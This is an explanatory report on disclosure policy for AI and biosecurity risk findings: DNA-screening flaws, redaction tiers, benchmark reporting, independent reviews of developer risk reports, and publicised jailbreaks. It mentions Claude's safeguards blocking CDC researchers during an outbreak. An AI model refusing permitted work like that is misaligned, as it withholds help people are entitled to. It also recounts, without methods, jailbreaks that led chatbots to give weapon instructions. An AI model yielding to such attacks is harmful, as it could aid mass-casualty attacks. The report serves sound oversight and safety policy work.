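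The most practical defence may be for DNA suppliers to catch dangerous orders, rather than a medical treatment or a change to the AI model. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most useful point at which to stop an attacker, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic relies on it and a few companies and countries dominate the supply of the more complex kind. If those companies recognise a dangerous order, the customer's knowledge is much less useful. Telling them about a new danger before telling the public could therefore reduce the hazard, even if the knowledge eventually spreads.

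### Telling only people who can act

Some biosecurity researchers would go further than a delay and keep many findings from the public indefinitely. They argue that only a small and fairly well-known group, including certain academics, officials and non-profit organisations, can do much about a biological threat. Telling that group secures most of the benefit, and a wider audience adds little except the chance that an attacker learns of the finding. Since nobody can take back a published finding, it makes sense to try telling only that group first.

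Computer security gives this view some support, because researchers there customarily tell the responsible company about a flaw before anyone else. It also gives the main reason to doubt the view, which is that if only the people who can fix a problem know about it, nobody outside can tell whether they have. A developer may have other priorities, or may regard the report as an embarrassment that will go away. Security researchers set deadlines to give companies a reason to hurry, but the deadlines cause friction. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that Google fell out with Microsoft in 2015 over a flaw that Google published under its rigid 90-day rule.

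An example with invented numbers shows when a deadline is worth the risk. Suppose a developer would take 200 days to fix a jailbreak without a deadline, but a 90-day deadline might persuade it to finish by day 80. Some attackers will find the method themselves while it is secret, so this example counts each day of secrecy as 0.3 of a day when the method is public.

| What happens | Secret days before the fix | Public days before the fix | Total hazard, in public days |
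|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, fixed on day 200 | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Deadline met, fixed on day 80 | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| Deadline missed, fixed on day 200 | 90 | 110 | 137 |

The deadline cuts the hazard by more than half if the developer meets it, but more than doubles the hazard if the developer misses it. On average, it reduces the hazard only if the developer has more than about a 68% chance of meeting it. That threshold rises to about 89% if attackers rarely find such methods unaided, so that a day on which the method is secret counts for only 0.1. For an open-weight model that is already public, or for knowledge that nobody can patch, the chance of a fix in time is close to zero, and publishing the details on a fixed date can only add to the hazard.

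These numbers leave out what the public gains from learning that a product is unsafe, and they are based on the tester publishing the whole method on day 90. The tester could instead enforce the deadline by announcing that a named developer received a report 90 days ago and has not fixed the problem. This would put much of the same pressure on the company. It would carry some attention hazard, because it tells people which model to attack, but far less hazard than publishing a working jailbreak.

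### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

The fullest attempt to follow the software procedure in AI and biology involved tools for designing proteins, not chatbots. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which check the customer and use software to screen orders for similarities to known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of a toxin that such software would miss. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of the resulting designs, and their screening missed them, according to participants on a Microsoft Research podcast.

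Horvitz showed the result to a few trusted people, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, which in computer security means a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The group then copied the emergency procedure that software companies use. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says one of the group's early questions was whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told.

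The group then tested screening software on about 76,000 AI designs based on 72 harmful proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but let many of the redesigned ones through. After the companies that make the software patched it, it still missed about 3% of the variants. The team most wanted the software to catch the designs that computer predictions rated as most likely to work.

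Nobody made any of the proteins, so no one knows how many of the designs, caught or missed, would have been dangerous. The 3% therefore measures how well the software recognises suspicious designs, not the share of real weapons that would get through. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University who praised the work, told WBHM that a laboratory test would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

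Accounts differ on how long the repair took. Wittmann recalls that every major screening program had a patch within a week or two. He probably means the patch for the first toxin, because Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners on the tests and fixes. Around July 2024, the group told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the updated software. The group posted a preliminary version of its paper that December, and *Science* published the final version on October 2, 2025.

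A strict 90-day deadline would have allowed time for the first patch but not for the wider one. The threat of a deadline would also have been unnecessary, because the screening companies wanted to know about the flaw. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist, said his first response was gratitude. AI developers may be less grateful for a report that makes a product look dangerous, so the project is good evidence that a delay can work with willing partners but little evidence about unwilling ones.

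The group spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. Wittmann says this took between a year and a half and nearly two years, compared with about two months for the experiments and first draft. Some of the experts the group consulted wanted full disclosure, while others warned about information hazards. When the group submitted a version without the sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked it to restore some of them.

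The solution was graded access. The group released anything that would give an attacker no real advantage over what was already public, and sorted the rest into three levels of sensitivity. The lowest contains the designs, the next adds the results showing which of them the software caught, and the highest contains the code. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, for access, stating their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, with rules for declassifying material once the risk has fallen and for choosing a successor if IBBIS closes.

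The committee approves requests by default. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable employer and a reason for asking should get access, and that anyone the committee rejects will receive the reasons and can reply. She also said that the final paper contains much more information than the preliminary version, and that even the earlier data had persuaded readers who found previous warnings about AI and biology too vague. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to endorse this kind of access scheme. The scheme's weak point is that the committee has to recognise dishonest applicants from paperwork and can't retrieve a file once it has sent it.

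The patch will not last indefinitely, and it only works where companies use it. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, screening against lists of known threats will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous remains a significant challenge. Diggans noted that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

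A delay may give enough time for a fix. Twist has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and Diggans thinks the number of people trying to misuse its services may be close to zero. This suggests that few attackers were waiting to exploit the flaw, so the long delay probably added little risk. Publishing a little sooner, once the patches were in place, would probably have added little risk too. Wittmann hopes that other teams will not need another year and a half to settle the same questions.

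## Whether redaction leaves enough for others to check

Even after a fix, testers have to decide how much of their work to show, and people disagree about how much other information they can remove along with the dangerous details. To judge a finding, readers need to know whether the test resembled a real danger and how hard the testers pushed the model. An attacker would want some of the same information.

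### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information from a biological test into three tiers. Eleven can go to the public. Four should stay within trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. The last three should reach only the few people who need them to make the model safe, such as its developer. The Forum calls the scheme precautionary, because information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

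In an imagined uplift study, a company gives 200 beginners a harmless laboratory task to plan and troubleshoot. Half have only the internet, and half also have the company's unreleased model. With the model, 30% succeed, compared with 15% without it. The testers spent 300 hours getting the model to perform as well as possible and found a jailbreak while doing so. The Forum's guidelines would divide the study roughly like this.

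| Part of the study | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| The research question, the field and the use of a controlled trial | The public |
| The volunteers' training | The public |
| The scores of 30% and 15%, and how the testers calculated them | The public, unless the details reveal a dangerous ability |
| One example task | The public, if it gives nothing dangerous away |
| The study's weaknesses | The public |
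| The model's name | The public, unless the result would help an attacker |
| A full account of the attack that the harmless task stands for | Trusted networks, or fewer people if the attack would be very severe |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks, or fewer people |
| A detailed reading of what the scores imply about risk | Trusted networks |
| How the testers improved the model's performance | Trusted networks, though the public might learn about the 300 hours |
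| The jailbreak | The developer, the evaluator and security agencies, until a fix or a fixed period has passed |
| Private test questions | The developer, evaluators and security agencies |

A member of the public could use this to conclude that the result is probably real, since if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more only about once in 90 such trials. But the same reader could not tell whether the harmless task requires the skills that a weapon would, which is what most of the argument over an uplift study is about, because the account of the attack is in the second tier.

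The division can also change once the results are in. The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as dependent on the results, and its footnotes allow the same for the volunteers' training and the exact branch of biology, so a company could move ten items after seeing how its model did. The brief names nobody outside the testing team to settle a dispute about where an item belongs. It also doesn't explain how someone joins a trusted network, while the DNA-screening project does explain this for its own data.

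The guidelines favour naming a model that is already public, even at some risk, because outside security experts can then help to fix it. But they put the fact that testers can exploit an unnamed model in the second tier, even when no method is given. Under a strict reading, the public might learn which model a company tested but not that anyone had got past its safeguards.

### Disagreement about elicitation methods

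Many of the experts the Forum consulted thought developers should publish elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement for the Forum to put these methods in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests that testers might publish how many hours they spent and their general approach, such as whether the model could use tools.

One argument for withholding the methods is that a technique for getting better answers about a harmless organism may also work for a dangerous one. This worry is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain by following a published recipe.

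The case for publishing test methods is that a low score means little without them. Suppose a developer treats 40% on some test as the danger mark and reports a score of 20%. If its testers spent one afternoon typing in questions, a team with 300 hours and better tools might have reached 45%. Publishing the hours would show how brief the testing was. To judge whether a longer test used its time well, an outside expert would also need to know at least what the testers tried.

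Another way round the problem is to have an independent tester do the elicitation. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of its model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio also asks developers for versions without safety filters. Readers still can't see every technique, but they don't have to rely on the developer's account of how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

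### Reassuring results in detail, alarming ones in summary

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They reason that the details of a test the model failed are less likely to help anyone cause harm, and that outsiders should be able to challenge a claim of safety. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level.

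Under that rule, the public would see reassuring results in detail and alarming ones in summary. There is a case for this, because a false claim of safety would do the most harm and a developer usually has little to gain from a false alarm.

False alarms still do harm, as the botulinum toxin case showed, and outsiders can't correct one if a report gives only a risk level. The rule can also reveal the dangerous results it is meant to hide. Suppose ten developers test their models and two find a dangerous ability. If those two each publish a paragraph and the other eight each publish 20 pages, anyone can identify the dangerous models by the length of the reports. This matters less if the two developers also announce their models' risk levels, which the Forum recommends in general but not in every case.

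Many results now fall between the two cases, as Anthropic's did when it could no longer clearly rule out a danger from Claude Opus 4. The Forum's brief has no separate rule for such a result, so a company could treat it as a near-miss and publish a lot, or as a danger and publish very little, and stay within the guidelines either way.

The more serious gap appears after a model crosses the threshold. The developer can no longer claim that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, so it has to claim that its safeguards will stop people from using that knowledge. By the experts' own reasoning, this reassuring claim also deserves plenty of openness. But the evidence against it consists of jailbreaks, which belong in the most private tier. As a result, the most important claims become harder for the public to check as models become more dangerous.

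The brief presents the tiers as the preliminary thinking of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms, which are the developers under test. Some of the advice protects business secrets as well as the public. For example, the Forum wants details of training data kept private partly to prevent misuse and partly for proprietary reasons. In a separate report, the Forum describes outside assessments as useful "in appropriate contexts", which leaves companies plenty of room to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

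None of this makes the tiers wrong. A biosecurity researcher with no stake in the industry would worry about publishing most items in the private tier. The public tier also includes information that would embarrass a careless developer, such as the study's weaknesses and how well people scored on the same test.

### RAND's scoring system

The Forum sorts information mainly by type, whereas the Meselson Center at RAND scores each project with the two forms in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*.

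The first form takes under half an hour. Its first question is whether the project is likely to create or worsen an information hazard. Anyone who answers "no" can skip the other questions about the hazard. Anyone who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, who might exploit it, how severe the harm could be, and what people would lose if the centre withheld it. The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Eight answers are scores from 1 to 5. Four rate likelihood, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". The other four rate consequences, in a part of the form that covers matters such as detecting misuse and tracing who was responsible.

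Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives beginners much better help with growing baker's yeast if they ask questions in a particular order. Yeast is harmless, but the same order might work for other organisms. The project leader gives likelihood scores of 3, 4, 2 and 3, which average 3, and consequence scores of 2, 1, 3 and 2, which average 2. RAND then converts the averages into "anchored scores". If these stay at 3 and 2, the finding falls in the intermediate risk group on a five-by-five grid.

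| Risk group | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on as normal |
| Intermediate | Carry on, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Carry on, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The testers would therefore announce that the order of the questions matters without revealing the order. That seems excessive for yeast, and nobody else could repeat the test. Even a finding with a middling likelihood and a low consequence score would be published without the method others need to check it.

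Averages can hide a single alarming answer. Consequence scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 also average 2. RAND also warns that a grid lumps together very different small probabilities. If a misuse would harm a million people, a 1% chance of it means 10,000 expected victims and a 0.01% chance means 100, yet both chances could fall in the same box. So the centre's leaders also read the written answers, and may calculate the expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events.

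An independent panel of internal and external experts can review the hardest cases, but the organisation's leaders decide when to call it and can overrule its advice. The framework encourages institutions to consider publishing anonymised cases or totals. Totals would show outsiders how often the centre held something back, but not whether it was right to do so.

Even so, one part of RAND's approach would be valuable in AI testing. Project leaders write down their view of the hazard early, and reviewers compare it with the leaders' final view. Suppose a developer rated a test as harmless in March, then called the results too dangerous to publish in June after its model did badly. Reviewers would see the change from the earlier form, and the developer would have to explain it. Sometimes it would have a good explanation, because tests do turn up unexpected dangers.

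Information in RAND's need-to-know category may leak as well. One member of the centre's expert panel pointed out that it is very difficult to control how far information spreads once the government has it. If a tester shares a finding with officials instead of publishing it, the finding will probably still reach people beyond the listed recipients.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The list has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives for different kinds of test, so no more than 23 apply to any one benchmark. A report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each.

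Hardly any of the criteria require a developer to disclose dangerous information. The developer should describe the kind of attacker it has in mind and the ability that would help that attacker. It should state the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers and whether another expert checked them. It should give the scores of human experts, or explain why it has none, and report how uncertain its own results are.

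The standard also covers how developers interpret their scores. They should explain what score would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before running the test. In an invented example, beginners score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, but a higher score proves little. A developer that announced this rule in advance could not later change the threshold to suit its result.

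Developers should also state which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher on such tests than models without them, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model more compliant also makes it less able. A reader who knew only that the developer had tested a version without safeguards might therefore overestimate how strict the test was.

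When a question is itself hazardous, the standard calls for one example with the dangerous parts blacked out. In McCaslin and colleagues' illustration, the missing passages include the organism's name and every laboratory step. Readers can still see the kind of task, the rough length of the missing parts of the answer, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. This is enough for them to tell whether the question tested memory or planning.

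If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. The developer is then not marked down for leaving them out. This is a sensible answer to the claim that hazards make openness impossible, but readers must then trust that body instead of the developer.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers these companies partly because they disclosed more than others. Counting criteria met at least in part, OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. All three reports came out before the standard, so a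 low score reflects information missing from the report rather than a broken rule.

There were seven criteria that no report met. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Hazard is a serious reason to withhold the elicitation details, but not the other two. Developers can publish an example question with redactions, as OpenAI had done in an earlier report, and they can state what would change their minds without discussing any biology. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI supports a similar conclusion.

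Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of its earlier models but left out human expert scores, which would have been harmless to include. Readers could therefore see only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

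Reed and colleagues graded companies' test reports against a standard they had helped to write. To limit bias, two of them usually graded the reporting of each test separately, all three settled the differences, and they sent their marks to the companies for comment. They accept that some judgements were subjective. The standard measures how fully a company reports a test, not how good the test was, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. It also doesn't yet cover uplift studies or red teaming, the tests that most resemble a real attempt at misuse.

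### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. SecureBio has not published the full set of questions, but it posts leading models' scores on a public dashboard, which covers more than a dozen measures and nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard shows that the leading models have overtaken human experts, an alarming result that SecureBio could publish without revealing any answers.

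All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined used some version of this test, but readers still could not easily compare them. Google DeepMind showed how uncertain its scores were but left out the experts' results, while OpenAI and Anthropic included the experts' results but did not show how uncertain their scores were.

OpenAI's version of the virology test misled readers, and nobody could have noticed from the report alone. Models had to pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better at virology. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which models have to identify every correct answer. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version was probably too easy to show the difference.

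OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so the company hid nothing. OpenAI's early set of questions also differed slightly from the final one, which may explain part of the change. But the episode shows that outsiders can check a private test without seeing its questions, if someone other than the developer owns the questions and runs them again on the same models.

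The Claude Opus 4 report included one test that nobody could check in this way, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic described it only in general terms, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning, or whether the answers were broad summaries or technical details. One redacted example would have helped, and would have done little to compromise the other 32 questions.

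Keeping questions private protects the test as well as the public. SecureBio doesn't show some of its tasks to any other organisation, and it compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall results, so the company can't train its model to pass particular questions. Its contracts forbid companies from training on any part of its tests.

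Keeping test questions private means fewer people can find mistakes. Even multiple-choice tests contain wrong answers. Someone eventually reports a mistake in a public test, but with a private test, readers have to trust the people who wrote and reviewed the answers. SecureBio writes many of the tests, runs them and publishes the results, and it sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs. It discloses this funding and never lets payment depend on the outcome. Still, a second organisation with access to the questions would be a useful check on its work.

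### Outside readers of unredacted reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides for independent reviewers who can read material withheld from the public. The version that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or privacy, to keep dangerous information from the public, or for legal or other reasons. It promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

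Outside reviewers get a version with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the strength of its reasoning and on the redactions, including whether the stated reasons for them are convincing and whether any hidden passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewers and the company. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the company freely. At least 200 employees also see the full report, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

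The policy requires such a review only when the report leaves out so much that a public reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions, and covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable". That term refers to the automation of AI research, not to weapons, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, calls this condition a very high bar. So a model could cross Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the company could black out most of that part of the report without having to show the full text to anyone outside.

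The company can still choose a review, and it says it is working towards making them routine. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can also demand one. The Trust gained this power and a veto over the choice of reviewers in April 2026, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). These are improvements, but they leave protection weakest in the area where the company has the best excuse for redacting.

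METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Neither covers biology or chemistry, but the reviews show how much outside checking depends on the terms reviewers work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers could say so.

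The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had better terms. METR saw a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

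Anthropic used its right to redact. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the cuts limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the cuts removed some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers learned that an independent group had seen the evidence and partly disagreed with the company, which is much more than they would have learned from Anthropic alone, but they could not judge for themselves who was right.

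The same dispute shows a flaw in the rule about compulsory reviews. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already reached the "dramatic acceleration" that its policy treats as one sign of a highly capable model, but whether a review becomes compulsory depends on what Anthropic concludes.

Newer arrangements give reviewers more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it was doing this because it can't publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six people involved can publish without prior approval.

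| Arrangement | What the reviewers see | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section | The internal report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's review of the AI research section | A private version of the report and internal data | Any information that is not public |
| METR's employee-level access | Internal tools and systems | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of how models work |
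| SecureBio's tests before release | A nearly finished model, with a version without safeguards on request | Confidential business information |

SecureBio's rules come closest to separating dangerous information from results that merely embarrass the developer. The developer sees the draft and can point out business secrets, but it has no authority to remove a poor result. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish, using a fixed list of topics that models should refuse, advice from outside experts, or both. It then tells readers whether the cuts affect its conclusions. These rules are SecureBio's own promises, and a developer that dislikes them can hire a different evaluator.

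Anthropic has also named SecureBio as one of its evaluators. If SecureBio reviewed the biological part of a risk report under its usual rules, the public would have an expert's word that nothing important had been redacted for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's policy allows this, since it lets different reviewers review different parts of a report.

### Legal duties to explain redactions

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so companies can change or drop them. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. Some of those revisions strengthened outside review, but future ones might not.

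California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish certain safety documents. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These duties apply even if a company changes its own policy.

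The law is weaker than a good outside review in one respect, because the developer writes the explanation and no independent expert has to read the missing text. A company that cited public safety to hide a bad result would run some risk, since the original would still exist if the state's attorney general investigated. But someone would first have to suspect the explanation was false, and employees or reviewers who had seen the original would be best placed to do so. The duty to keep the full text is therefore most useful alongside outside review. A reviewer who thinks a redaction is unjustified can object publicly without revealing what it hides, and the state can then ask to see the original.

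## What public exposure has achieved and what it gave away

Reviewers who object to a redaction and testers who take a chatbot's answers to a newspaper both rely on publicity to make the developer respond. People who favour restriction doubt that publicity is worth the risk, because they expect developers to fix most weaknesses after a private report and worry that news coverage gives ideas to people who would not have had them. Five cases from 2022 to 2026 offer some evidence on both points, though none was designed to measure the effects of publicity.

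### Two warnings from testers

The earliest case came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that uses AI to look for new medicines. While preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, its staff tested how their own model could be misused. The test produced the 40,000 molecules predicted to act like nerve agents. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that these included known chemical weapons missing from the model's training data, which makes the rest harder to dismiss as noise. The team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would be as toxic as predicted.

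The firm was the model's developer, so it needed nobody's permission and no developer disputed the finding. The paper recommended restricted access to such models, a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethics training for scientists. These suggestions were addressed to a whole field, and it is hard to trace any particular change to them. The figure of 40,000 molecules has been remembered better than the advice. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), whose Japanese title means roughly "the day AI gives rise to biological weapons", still had the figure in its headline, although the article added that quite a few scientists think current precautions are enough. Each retelling repeats the idea that a drug-discovery model can design poisons, which is an idea hazard that keeping the structures private did nothing to reduce.

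The second warning concerned a commercial chatbot. In May 2025, days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections, the American non-profit FAR.AI announced on social media that one of its researchers had bypassed them in about six hours. FAR.AI apparently tested the released model without an invitation. It said Claude had produced more than 15 pages of instructions for making a chemical weapon, but it did not publish them and described its method only in general terms.

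To judge how dangerous the instructions were, FAR.AI showed them to two other companies' chatbots, and both rated them as serious help. These ratings are weak evidence because the chatbots can make the same mistakes about chemistry as Claude. Sharing the instructions also put a copy on both companies' computers. Anthropic had said at launch that its new protections concentrated on biological weapons, which it thought accounted for most of the risk, so the test may have exposed a gap that the company had knowingly left. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

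### Transcripts in the New York Times

The newspaper investigations reached far more people. According to the Star's reprint of the April 2026 New York Times report, expert testers gave the Times more than a dozen conversations, including some with publicly available chatbots. Relman's account was the most alarming because the chatbot's plan covered the pathogen, its release and how to avoid getting caught.

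Besides keeping quiet for fear of inspiring an attack, he withheld the name of the company that hired him because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with it. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient. Readers can't check either claim, because they don't know which chatbot he means.

Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, let the Times name the chatbots he had questioned, and the newspaper printed the subjects of several conversations. Another scientist said a Google product had given him 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He asked for anonymity because he feared that speaking out would damage his career, which suggests that developers are not the only people who discourage testers from going public.

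In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague carried them to a White House meeting. Nearly three years later, Times reporters ran their own test using a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus. Officials had received a vivid private warning, but it had not led to a lasting fix. However, the Times did not establish that the later answers were accurate, and both models and safeguards had changed a great deal in between.

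### Real users and the Wall Street Journal

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published accounts, mostly from inside the industry, of hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world who had asked about poisons and biological weapons the previous summer. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons.

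Specialists in biology and terrorism later read the conversations and judged some of the answers lethally accurate, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business. Company employees thought the instructions were simple enough for a high-school student with a keen interest in biology, according to *WSJ*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the investigation.

Most of this material did not come from a test. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implied that the conversations were ordinary use. But Mediafax's *WSJ* reports that people familiar with similar exchanges with Claude, Gemini and Grok could not say whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots. A developer deciding whether to close an account faces the same uncertainty.

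The investigation revealed that OpenAI had suspended the accounts but had not told the police, even about a user who got detailed instructions for a poison and spoke of killing his parents. No experiment on a model could have shown this. American federal law did not require OpenAI to report the users. The company replied that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and that it tests every model before release. The reply did not explain why it had not reported the users, which is a matter of company policy rather than of how well a model refuses.

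DonanımHaber, a Turkish outlet, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* investigation added momentum to new legislation in Congress. One bill would require developers to report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days. Another would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or stop a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day. But House members introduced the reporting bill in June, a month before the Journal's article, so the article can't have caused it.

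According to Constantin, the Journal also reported on tests by Cisco in which researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. It is unclear whether the developers knew about the tests in advance. The coverage gave success rates and described the approach in general terms, but did not include the models' answers.

Constantin also mentions the opposite failure, in which Claude's safeguards blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If developers are criticized only when their models answer too much, they have a reason to make filters stricter at the expense of people trying to control a disease. Reporting both kinds of error, as this coverage did, makes that less likely.

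### An email that went unanswered

The Mindgard case has the clearest timeline. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could get past the safeguards on two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which then answered questions about biological weapons and assassinations. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), which carries the BBC's report, gives the dates. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. The BBC's report came out at the end of September.

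Mindgard named the models and the kinds of answers they gave, but it withheld the key details of the method and did not claim that the answers would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside input, was discussing the findings with Mindgard and had generally seen a high refusal rate for such requests in its own tests. It also began an internal review.

Both companies' claims about refusals could be true. A model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests typed in plainly and almost none from someone with a working jailbreak. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak works the model "will talk about any topic". A developer's average refusal rate therefore doesn't disprove a tester's claim to have found a reliable way around the refusals.

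By the standards of computer security, 47 days is a short wait; Google Project Zero would have allowed 90. But a longer wait would have reduced the hazard only if Moonshot had been working on a fix, and it had not replied. Kimi is also an open-weight model, so Moonshot can only improve the version it hosts and train the next model differently. Publication was probably more useful to people deciding whether to build a service on Kimi than to anyone hoping the existing models would become safe.

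### Plausible text and real capability

Developers answered the New York Times in a similar tone but made three different claims. Google mainly argued that the information wasn't new, since its own biology experts had found it publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI addressed the effect, saying that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Sanderford's remark on Anthropic's behalf about plausible-sounding text concerned whether the answers were complete and correct.

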